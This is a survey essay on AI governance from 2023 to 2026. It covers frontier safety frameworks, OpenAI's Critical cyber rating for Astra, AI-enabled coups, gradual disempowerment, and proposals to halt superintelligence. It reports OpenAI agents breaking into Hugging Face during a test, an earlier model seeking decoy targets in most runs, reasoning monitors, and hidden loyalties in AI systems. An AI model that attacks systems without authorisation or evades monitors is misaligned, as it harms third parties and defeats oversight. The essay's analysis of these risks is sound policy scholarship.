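The paper by Bengio and colleagues, published in *Science* in May 2024 with 25 authors, proposed a way to legislate despite disagreement about how fast AI would improve. Strict requirements would take effect automatically when models reached specified abilities, and would relax if progress slowed. A sceptic who expects no such models should have little objection to the law, because the strict requirements would never apply. Bengio and colleagues also wanted governments to monitor the use of supercomputers, give auditors deep access to models and be ready to halt development. Since testing cannot prove that a model lacks dangerous abilities, they would require developers to show in a safety case that the risks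 are acceptably low.

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" (2024) called on large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Until laws were ready, it urged companies to make "if-then" commitments, which specify the precautions they will take if a model shows a particular dangerous ability.

### What companies promised

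Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December. Both linked stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities. OpenAI's framework covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and AI that improves itself (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026), so it includes concerns from both sides of the field.

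In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, according to the news site Semafor. It would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. The 2013 race model predicts roughly this behaviour, since a developer in that model can be only as safe as its lead allows. The change is therefore evidence for the view of Anderljung and colleagues that voluntary commitments would not be enough, even from a company that takes the danger seriously.

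OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework later that year. Much of the framework dated from 2023, and the company's models were approaching or crossing its thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The model Astra prompted much of this work.

### A cyber threshold in practice

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and write working exploits for them. A model also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

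On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Responding before the result was certain fits the advice of Bengio and colleagues to leave a margin for what tests miss.

OpenAI then gathered more evidence, reported in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. But the model might have seen some of the material in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public only that summer. All were in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra succeeded much more often than OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate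 assessment led by experts, it built an attack that let it run commands on the underlying computer once a well-protected browser opened a single file.

On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra at the Critical level, the first of its models to reach it. The company then had to protect against both malicious people using the model and the model itself taking unauthorised actions. The safeguards for these two risks only partly overlap.

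OpenAI trained Astra to refuse to help malicious users. In tests, it refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with attacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. An attacker can keep trying after a refusal, so OpenAI also watches for abuse and lets only selected testers use the most advanced cyber functions. These measures would not stop a model that started an attack on its own initiative.

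To address that danger, OpenAI isolated its training systems more strictly and added monitors that read the model's reasoning and stop actions that look unauthorised. After its agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test in July, OpenAI also placed decoy targets in a simulation of the test. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. The improvement is large, but it would mean less if Astra could tell that the targets were decoys.

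OpenAI warned that these safeguards might mistakenly interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. Dafoe's 2018 agenda had put the added cost of safety at no more than about 10%, on the view that safety is easy. The comparison is loose because he meant the full cost of preventing catastrophe, but one safeguard alone may already exceed that figure.

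OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. On 5 November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, it gave a small group of vetted customers a more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rated Critical. Crossing the threshold delayed a release and restricted access, which will satisfy many people who worry mainly about criminals. People who expect a capable model to deceive its testers have less reason to be reassured, especially since OpenAI defined the threshold, ran most of the published tests and judged its own safeguards sufficient.

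### Objections to thresholds

Critics of this approach can point out that many harms come from systems that do not cross a threshold. A hiring tool that rejects women may need little computing power and have no dangerous capabilities. Testing one model also cannot show whether two armies will rush to automate their defences because each fears the other. Shevlane and colleagues explicitly excluded structural risks from their paper because these depend heavily on conditions outside the model.

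Anderljung and his colleagues reply that frontier regulation should be only one part of AI policy and that governments should also deal urgently with present harms. Bengio and his colleagues add that present and future risks often have similar causes and solutions. A legislature can pass one law on hiring tools and another on frontier models. But regulators have limited staff and time, so the reply holds only if governments actually do both.

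Another objection is that a test score does not measure added risk. Suppose a criminal group already breaks into 20 hospitals a year with existing tools. A new model might raise that to 22, or to 200, and its ExploitBench score would be the same in either case. Anderljung and colleagues accept that added risk is what matters, and would call an ability dangerous only if access to the model significantly increases the risk compared with what people could do without it. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) accordingly mentions two kinds of risk assessment that a law could require: testing for dangerous capabilities, and estimating the likelihood and impact of key risks. Righetti's calculation for GovAI was of the second kind, which is more demanding.

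The published evidence on Astra and GPT-6 Cyber mostly does not provide such an estimate. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber had helped to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet. It said 588 of the flaws were previously unknown, so an attacker could not have looked them up. But the number does not show how many of the flaws attackers would have found anyway, or how many of them defenders will fix first. Mozilla has begun to repair 81 serious flaws that the model found in its Firefox browser. The same ability could therefore reduce harm if defenders get it early and act quickly.

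Rules for frontier AI may also favour the largest firms. *Frontier AI Regulation*, which had authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, acknowledges that licences could concentrate power in the companies that hold them. It also warns that regulators who depend on those companies for expertise may come to share their views. The paper argues that a computing threshold exempts small developers, and that anyone who can afford to cross it can probably afford to comply. It also suggests powers against the abuse of market dominance and public support for access to safer systems.

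This is a good answer to the worry that paperwork will overwhelm small firms, at least while the threshold stays high. It is a less convincing answer to the worry about influence, because the companies above the threshold still know the most about what a reasonable standard would be. Restricted access creates a similar problem. If only a few companies have the best tools for finding flaws, they also decide which security researchers may use them.

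### From safety to security

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Department of Commerce renamed the American counterpart the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the change as a move away from burdensome regulation, but the center would still study cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

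For people concerned with discrimination, the British change supported the first objection to thresholds. The Bletchley Declaration had at least called bias critically important, but 15 months later the institute the summit produced had set it aside. The governments kept their focus on the risks most like traditional security threats, which involve an identifiable enemy and a weapon.

The name change's effect on work about loss of control is less clear. The word "security" suggests a human adversary but can also cover a misaligned model. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues told developers to defend against employees, outsiders and the model itself. Five months after changing its name, the British institute announced a fund of about £15 million for alignment research. The new name is therefore better evidence of which reasons the government found persuasive in 2025 than of what the institute's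 researchers feared.

Companies adopted similar language. In October 2026 OpenAI published *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which introduces a plan for strengthening cyber defence. It describes a limited period in which defenders can benefit from advanced AI before strong offensive abilities become widely available. It mentions the dangers of malicious actors and of AI systems that act beyond their intended boundaries. By 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company was organising its safeguards by stage. It would contain models during research, test their alignment and monitor their behaviour during internal use, and protect against both misuse and misalignment after release. Criminals outside the company usually can't misuse a model before its release unless they steal it, but a misaligned model could do harm during research.

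## Concentrated power, gradual disempowerment and AI as normal technology, 2024–2026

An AI company's managers, or officials if a government controls the project, can use a new model as soon as it works, while criminals outside the project cannot. If these managers or officials wanted to seize power, they would want a model that did exactly what they asked. The safeguards that companies adopted from 2023 protect mostly against outsiders and against the model itself, so they do little to stop insiders from using a model to seize power.

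### Seizing power without soldiers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined the danger in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). Nobody can take over a country alone. A general who wants to arrest the members of a parliament needs soldiers to do it, officials to carry on working afterwards and engineers to keep the power stations running, and any of them may refuse. Dafoe's 2018 agenda had warned that autonomous weapons could remove this check on an established dictator. *AI-enabled coups* also covered how a small group might gain power in the first place, including in a democracy.

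In their scenario, AI systems become good enough to do the work of soldiers and officials. Institutions then replace people with these systems, which are cheaper and faster. The systems obey whoever has the authority to instruct them, so a few people can do what used to require thousands of willing helpers.

Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, discussed three ways an AI-enabled coup could happen. Plotters could turn a country's existing armed forces to their own use, a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances. Building a private force would require factories and probably a large technological lead, but an elected leader would not need such a lead because the state already has weapons and government offices.

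Plotters might also hide their control. Suppose a company secretly trains drone software to obey the company's chief executive in a crisis, then sells the software to an army. The drones follow the chain of command in every test, so the army has no reason to suspect anything. The problem resembles Bostrom's treacherous turn, except that the hidden goal is a person's rather than the AI's.

By Burden's definition these drones are aligned, since they act on the values of a particular entity. Better alignment research would make them obey the chief executive more reliably. Developers could instead train systems to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers sometimes do. But somebody would have to decide what counts as illegal during a constitutional crisis, and somebody else would have to check that nobody had removed the rule. These governance questions would remain even if the technical problem were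 solved.

The weakest premise is that institutions will hand over so much force before they build new checks. Officers have good reason to distrust a weapon that could replace them, and a plot is much harder to carry out if an army buys its systems from several independent companies.

People who worry only about misalignment have a reason to prevent coups too. They may also object that if AI systems conquer a country and then hand it to the person who gave the order, alignment seems to have worked, and humanity has escaped what they consider the worse outcome. A reader who commented on *AI-enabled coups* accepted that this would be some evidence of successful alignment, but thought that a coup attempt would also make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power. The plotters would have to trust AI with force, and they couldn't easily use other people to supervise it.

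Researchers who accept this risk model need to work out how to detect hidden loyalties, who inside a company or ministry is allowed to instruct its most capable systems, and how to keep records that the person in charge cannot erase. They also have reason to distrust mergers between rival projects, a remedy from the 2013 race model, because a merger would leave fewer outsiders able to resist the merged project's leaders.

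### When states and firms no longer need people

80,000 Hours introduced Davidson's work by connecting it to the history of democracy. In its account, the Industrial Revolution made democracy easier to sustain because countries needed educated and capable citizens to use new technologies and stay competitive. AI that can do those citizens' work may reverse the trend. Someone could exploit the change to stage a coup, but people could also lose their influence without anyone plotting against them.

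Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues made this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They pointed out that people influence large institutions partly through explicit means, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions depend on them. A firm needs workers and customers, and a state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so both lose something when they treat people badly.

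As AI replaces people in these roles, the institutions lose less by ignoring them. Suppose a government collects 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages, and automation gradually reduces this share to 10%, with most of the rest coming from a few AI companies. A general strike would then threaten much less of the government's revenue. Citizens could still vote, but the government would have more reason than before to listen to the companies. Kulveit and his colleagues compared such a state to one that is funded by oil and can therefore neglect its citizens.

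Losses in one area make others more likely. Companies can use their wealth to influence politics and culture, and the resulting laws and attitudes may favour further automation. Each decision to automate can be reasonable for the person who makes it, since a firm that keeps its human workers may lose to one that replaces them. The danger is therefore structural and resembles the value erosion in Dafoe's agenda, but Kulveit and colleagues explained in more detail than Dafoe which institutions would change and why.

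All of this could happen even if every AI system understood its owner perfectly and did what the owner wanted. In Part I of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, by contrast, AI systems pursue measurable targets that differ from what people want. If Garfinkel was right that alignment makes systems more useful, solving alignment could even speed up the process, because firms would have better substitutes for their workers.

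It is less clear that states treat people well because they need them. The Soviet Union needed industrial workers and still repressed them, while many democracies support retired people. But retired people vote and have relatives who work, so their treatment does not show what would happen if almost nobody's labour mattered.

Owning the AI companies would protect people only while a state enforced the rights that go with their shares and votes, and the state is one of the institutions that would be changing. Honest AI advisers could warn people in time, but advice doesn't remove competition. A manager might learn that automation is weakening citizens everywhere and still find that stopping would only bankrupt the firm. This is a good reason not to rely on better information alone, but it doesn't show that voters would fail to act while they still had the power to restrain every firm at once.

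Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts two ways AI might lead to an existential catastrophe. On the "decisive" hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or an irreversible decline. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, many less severe disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares the accumulative process to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total does lasting damage.

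The disruptions she had in mind were mostly the subjects of AI ethics: unaccountable systems, bias, misinformation, loss of privacy, malicious use, and political, economic or environmental instability. For example, if years of misinformation destroyed trust in elections while cyberattacks weakened electricity companies, a financial crisis that society could once have survived might lead to a general breakdown. Like Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's indirect routes to catastrophe, this argument gives people who fear extinction a reason to care about ordinary social harms.

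Gradual disempowerment is also slow, but it need not end in a breakdown. A world in which people had lost all influence might look rich and orderly. Kasirzadeh's scenario does require a collapse, and it is hard to know how close one is. Kasirzadeh suggested using historical trends, expert opinion and continuous monitoring to set a critical threshold, but left setting it to other work. Societies also repair damage between shocks. Until somebody can measure both the damage and the repair, the fact that a society has not collapsed does not help determine whether danger is accumulating.

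Both accounts therefore make measurement an important part of the research. Kulveit and colleagues wanted to track how much of the economy and of public decision-making still depends on people, and to study ways of limiting AI's influence and strengthening that of citizens. They conceded that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for preventing disempowerment. Testing a single model would reveal little about disempowerment, so the work needs economists and political scientists, and needs them before any dramatic incident occurs.

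### Ten challenges and a test for which can wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, considered a much faster transition. They argued against people who expect superintelligence and treat alignment as the only problem that matters. On that view, people either fail to align AI and lose control for good, or succeed and ask it to solve everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse added that AI governance had not been exclusively about misalignment, citing Dafoe's 2018 agenda as an example.

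Their causal argument starts from research. Total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the amount of work AI systems can do grows far faster. They estimated in March 2025 that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about 4.5 times a year, and that better algorithms were cutting the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together, these have the same effect as increasing training computing power more than tenfold each year, not counting improvements made after training.

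A contribution growing at this rate can seem unimportant until shortly before it dominates. If AI contributed 1% as much research effort as people and its contribution grew tenfold each year, it would match the human contribution after two years and be ten times as large after three. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

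People and institutions would not speed up as much. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. The first atomic test would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

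They expect such a period to bring ten "grand challenges", some of which are also opportunities:

- AI systems might take over.
- New technologies might be highly destructive, such as engineered viruses and swarms of drones.
- Whoever controls superintelligence might use it to take power.
- Somebody might make a particular set of values or institutions permanent.
- Societies would have to decide what rights digital beings should have.
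- Countries and companies might race to claim resources in space.
- Competition might take new and harmful forms.
- AI might improve or damage people's ability to reason together.
- Enormous wealth would have to reach people who did not already have it.
- Other challenges would be ones that nobody had foreseen.

MacAskill and Moorhouse respond to the objection that an aligned superintelligence would handle most of this better than people could today. They accept that it could solve some of the problems, and they offer a test for which ones can wait. People should start work on a problem now if it will arise before superintelligent help is available, or if the chance to solve it will be gone by then.

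A chance to act can disappear for several reasons. An early decision, like the first law on ownership in space, may set a precedent. Some solutions, such as reforming a slow institution, take years to put in place. Others, such as an agreement to share power, depend on people not yet knowing who will benefit. Bostrom gave the same reason for proposing his common good principle early.

Early work is also worthwhile if it makes superintelligent help available sooner, more trustworthy or accessible to more people. For example, a government that removes legal obstacles to using AI advice may be able to use that advice when a crisis comes. By contrast, the question of how to pay for very long retirements can probably wait, because it would arise only after medicine had greatly extended people's lives, and a government could correct a bad first answer.

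Applying the test still takes a lot of judgement, because someone has to predict which problems will come first. Dafoe had argued that detailed blueprints written many years in advance would almost certainly fail. Much of what MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend would still be worthwhile if the predictions were wrong, such as building AI tools that help people negotiate and make decisions, and making the people who run AI projects more accountable. They also want to keep data centres and important parts of the chip industry spread across democratic countries. Their agenda is broad, like Dafoe's portfolio, but researchers can rank its topics by asking what becomes impossible later.

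The urgency depends on the speed of the transition, which is the premise most open to doubt. Progress grows in proportion to research effort only if discoveries do not become harder to find. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reviewed the dispute in late 2026. The writer Ramez Naam had argued that AI could still automate only short pieces of AI research, and the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas had argued that each improvement was costing more than the last. On the other side, the evaluation organisation METR studied Anthropic's internal progress and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of a recent acceleration. Outsiders cannot easily check that study because it used non-public data and Anthropic's own measure of capability.

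*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates the speed of change from its direction when assessing predictions of imminent superintelligence, a distinction that is also useful here. If progress took fifty years, MacAskill and Moorhouse would have a much weaker case for acting immediately, because institutions would have time to adapt. Gradual disempowerment could still happen, because it depends on people becoming unnecessary, however long that takes.

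### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicts a slower and more familiar future. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI normal because they think people can remain in control of it and that its effects will take decades to spread through society. They still consider AI important, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

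"AI as Normal Technology" argues that technologies change society in stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people then have to change their habits and organisations to use those products well. A sudden improvement in methods does not produce a sudden change in habits and organisations. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until they redesigned buildings, jobs and training around it.

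AI has met similar obstacles. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which helps only after the doctor has recognised the problem. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These examples are good evidence about past adoption but weaker evidence about later systems that can carry out long tasks with little help, because organisations may need to change less to use them.

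Narayanan and Kapoor also think "superintelligence" is a poor guide to policy. They argue that people are powerful because of their tools and knowledge, so AI should be compared with people who use AI, not with people working without it. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Both predictions are testable, although Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that the predictions still needed more precise definitions.

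Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities may grow indefinitely, but they argue that humans would lose control only if capable systems also gained power and that power then escaped human control. People who fear superintelligence concentrate on aligning very powerful systems. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead prevent systems from gaining so much power by restricting what each one can access, monitoring it, and stopping it automatically when it crosses a limit.

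Narayanan and Kapoor, like Garfinkel in his cleaning robot example, expect ordinary caution to help, because an owner would switch off a robot that stole paperclips long before giving it control of a factory. This argument is weaker if a system behaves well until it has more power. They regard such deception as an important engineering problem and expect AI to help developers detect it.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because the risk may be zero and further research might show whether it is. They compare it with an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements ruled out a collision. They worry more about inequality, surveillance, job losses and damage to democracy. Their view is close to Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk, but they think such harms are unlikely to be existential and blame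 the current path of capitalism more than deliberate attackers.

"AI as Normal Technology" presents competition as less dangerous than the 2013 race model did. It cites self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo succeeded while Cruise and Uber lost ground after taking greater risks. Its counterexample is social media, where companies neglected safety for years, partly because it is hard to prove that a particular product caused a particular harm. Regulation is needed most where customers and courts cannot identify who was careless.

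Their main policy aim is resilience, a society's capacity to withstand shocks and recover from them. In a deceptive email campaign, for instance, an attacker may ask a model only to write a persuasive message, and the model cannot tell whether the message is for an advertisement or a fraud. Email filters, secure browsers and trained staff can still stop the attack. Many of these defences would work as well against a misaligned AI system as against a human criminal.

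Some measures are therefore useful however AI develops. Narayanan and Kapoor list early warning systems, whistleblower protections, reporting of serious incidents and more technical expertise in government. They oppose most attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few organisations, because knowledge spreads and a single leak could leave a society that had relied on restriction unprotected. They also want research on questions that tests of dangerous capabilities don't cover, especially how attackers actually use AI.

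The essay gave many people outside the existential-risk community their own position on AI's future. A reviewer in Jotwell, a legal journal, thought its title could become a catchphrase for disaffected legal scholars and policy specialists. The reviewer also noted that the argument does not extend to laws against harms that generative AI already causes, such as misinformation and deepfakes. Narayanan and Kapoor had previously worked on those present harms. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they gave the essay's success as a reason to spend more time on AI's medium-term effects, which they now planned to cover in a book.

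The premise that slow adoption gives society time to respond is the most open to doubt. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes it and five other claims, including that progress in AI has strict speed limits and that control can be enough without alignment. AI companies are a particularly difficult case for Narayanan and Kapoor because they can use a new model in their own research immediately, without waiting for hospitals, courts or factories to reorganise.

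Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in September 2025, in their renamed newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. They argued that governments and organisations therefore have many opportunities to intervene between a new capability and its effects. They said this would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the AI system.

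The argument is less useful against the other risk models in this section. Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their essay, so the essay gives little reassurance about a coup by people who control an army's AI systems. Slow adoption would only delay gradual disempowerment. A better reply to Kulveit and colleagues is the essay's prediction that more and more jobs will consist of directing and supervising AI, because institutions would then still need people.

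### How the authors answered the events of 2026

In 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson agreed with Kapoor and Narayanan that AI would affect jobs slowly, but disagreed with them about safety. He thought the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons justified "extraordinary" government action, including limits on what companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan responded that May in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*.

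"AI as Normal Technology" makes two separate arguments that readers often combined. The first is that AI will not quickly replace most workers because adoption is slow. But slow adoption does not protect anyone from criminals, who can use a new tool without reorganising a company. The second argument is that the risk of misuse depends on whether a capability helps attackers more than defenders. Software that automatically searches for security flaws has outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download it, yet defenders have gained a great deal from it because they know their own systems best.

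They did not expect the same result automatically this time. Schools, hospitals and small government agencies would be at real risk, they wrote, and restricting access might help in the short run. But they estimated that freely available models were at most a few months behind the leading ones, so restriction could gain only a little time. They argued that governments should use it to strengthen defences, for example by testing hospital networks with AI and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

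Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that resilience requires passing legislation, spending money and coordinating many agencies, and they think the US federal government does all of these badly. By contrast, a president can restrict a company with a single order. They answered that a country relying on restriction would suffer even more when a cheaper way to train models made restriction fail. That is a good reason to want resilience, but it doesn't make a government better able to provide it.

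The July attack on Hugging Face supported one part of their position and challenged another. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that the company could not use leading American models to defend itself and had to use Chinese ones, because the Trump administration had made companies limit their models' cyber abilities as a condition of release. The restrictions had hurt a defender, as Narayanan and Kapoor had warned they might. Frustration over this led more than 40 organisations to form an alliance to develop open security tools, although Platformer considered it mostly a lobbying effort.

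But an attack by OpenAI's own agents during a test is hard to reconcile with the claim that risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it. One could answer that giving agents a route to the internet is already a kind of deployment, but then governments have to watch what companies do inside their laboratories as well as what they sell. The incident does not appear in *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their most important essays to August 2026.

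Kapoor and Narayanan have responded more directly to reports of rapid progress. In May, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor a full record of the work. They still accepted the experiment as further evidence that agents can make progress on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

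By July, Narayanan was stating the general thesis more cautiously. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a lecture to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity occurred, perhaps through AI systems that build better AI systems. The previous September, he and Kapoor had expected their argument to hold even if AI systems improved themselves. He still denied that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work, and said he was not very worried about the possibility.

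In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision. Its chart showed 0% of the work at the highest level of automation. Narayanan did not think these figures meant an intelligence explosion was close. He compared AI research to programming, where many teams already have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers and deliver software only moderately faster. Even if AI could do every task that people know how to specify, he expected people to remain essential for the work between tasks, which is harder to define.

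He thought this dependence on people was good for safety because it gives them regular chances to notice problems and change direction. People could lose that control in a closed loop, where AI systems improve AI without those chances for people to step in. Narayanan therefore called closed loops a more important and more practical target for regulation than computing power or superintelligence. He welcomed a new statement from OpenAI that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely.

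## Superintelligence returns to the centre, 2025–2026

Narayanan wanted regulators to concentrate on closed loops. Others wanted governments to ban superintelligence, and by September 2026 they had a bill in the US Senate. MIRI's original fear was becoming the basis for a policy proposal while researchers were still adding coups and gradual disempowerment to the list of dangers. People who shared that fear drew different conclusions. MIRI wanted states to agree to stop, while a group of security strategists expected states to stop one another by threatening sabotage.

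### From extinction to a halt

MIRI worked mainly on technical research until mid-2023, when it began to put more effort into policy and communication. Two members of its Technical Governance Team later wrote *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda that lists about 400 questions and focuses on how the world could halt AI development if it decided to.

Their premise is the classic argument about a misaligned superintelligence, which MIRI's *The Problem* restates for systems made by machine learning. Developers adjust billions of numbers until such a system's behaviour scores well, rather than writing a goal into it, so the resulting goal may only resemble the one they rewarded. Garfinkel had hoped that clumsy early failures would show developers what to fix, but MIRI expects many of the important problems to appear only in systems powerful enough for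 a failure to be fatal. It also warns that rejecting systems for dangerous reasoning during training may only make that reasoning harder to detect. Its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the case to a general audience in a 2025 bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and finding out may take decades, then developers have to wait. A company or country that waits alone will only fall behind, so everyone has to stop together. Barnett and Scher saw too little political will for a global halt in 2025, so they proposed a smaller first step that even a government that doubts the danger might want. Governments would build an "Off Switch", the laws, institutions and technical means to halt dangerous projects everywhere if they later choose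 to.

They compare this plan with three alternatives. In the first, the US government races to build superintelligence and uses it to control everyone else's AI. In the second, companies carry on with little interference, and in the third, countries hold one another back by threatening sabotage. Barnett and Scher rate how much of each danger would remain:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in, such as a permanent dictatorship |
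|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The halt is rated at least as well as every alternative in every column of the table. But the ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and they assume that the halt works. They also leave out two drawbacks that Barnett and Scher acknowledge separately: a halt would be difficult to achieve and would delay AI's benefits. The table also shows how the field's reasons had converged. Around 2019, misuse, war and dictatorship gave people grounds to work on AI governance even if they doubted the argument about superintelligence. Here the same dangers are additional reasons for a halt, which is the remedy that argument calls for.

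### What a halt would involve

In November 2025 Scher and other members of the team drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, whose members would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²². President Biden's order had only required reports, for runs above 10²⁶. The treaty would forbid training another model on the scale of China's DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, though people could go on using existing models. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

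Training methods keep becoming more efficient, so a limit on computing power would not be enough by itself. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into better methods, and inspectors would interview scientists and rely on whistleblowers. Shulman and Armstrong's worry about monitoring scientists still applies to this part of the plan, because ideas are much harder to find than data centres.

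Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. They therefore argue that the treaty has to cover every country, and that its members would use sanctions or directly disrupt a project if necessary. They concede that the plan gives up useful technology and the American lead, could expose secrets to inspectors, and carries some risk of authoritarian abuse.

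Scher and colleagues do not ask readers to accept MIRI's 90% estimate of the chance of extinction. Many experts put it at around 10%, and Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. This is a strong argument for drastic action, but a weaker one for a halt. Suppose unrestricted development carried a 10% risk and strict licensing could reduce it to 2%. Removing the last two percentage points would then have to justify the halt's additional drawbacks. Scher and colleagues reject licensing because regulators don't know how to align a superintelligence either, so the choice between the two policies still depends on how hard alignment is.

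### Other reasons for a ban

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposed a similar policy to address a broader set of dangers. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) lists the concentration of power in a few giant companies, the disruption of work and public knowledge, new weapons, war between states that fear a rival's advantage, and finally loss of control. Aguirre thinks many of these dangers would remain even if developers solved alignment.

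His remedy depends on distinguishing three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A chess program plays very well but can do nothing else, while a chatbot can do many tasks but may need constant supervision. He wants to prevent systems that match or exceed the best humans in all three properties, since they could replace people entirely. Governments would measure the computing power companies use to train and run models, and set hard limits on it. Developers of systems that combined the three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Developers of narrower or more closely supervised "Tool AI" would have some protection from that liability.

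Aguirre's proposal resembles the future of separate services that Drexler had expected, but Drexler thought this might come about largely through specialisation, whereas Aguirre wants the law to require it. The proposal restricts research less than MIRI's treaty would, so it is more vulnerable to improvements in method. A company might get around the rule by combining several permitted tools into one autonomous system, without breaking any limit on training.

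In October 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Someone who feared extinction would care most about the scientific consensus, while someone who feared losing a job or living under the control of a few companies could rely on the requirement for public support. The statement was thus an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same policy for different reasons, as Stix and Maas had recommended.

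### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) takes a different approach, starting from how states behave when no authority can protect them. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, formerly the head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who later became Meta's chief AI officer.

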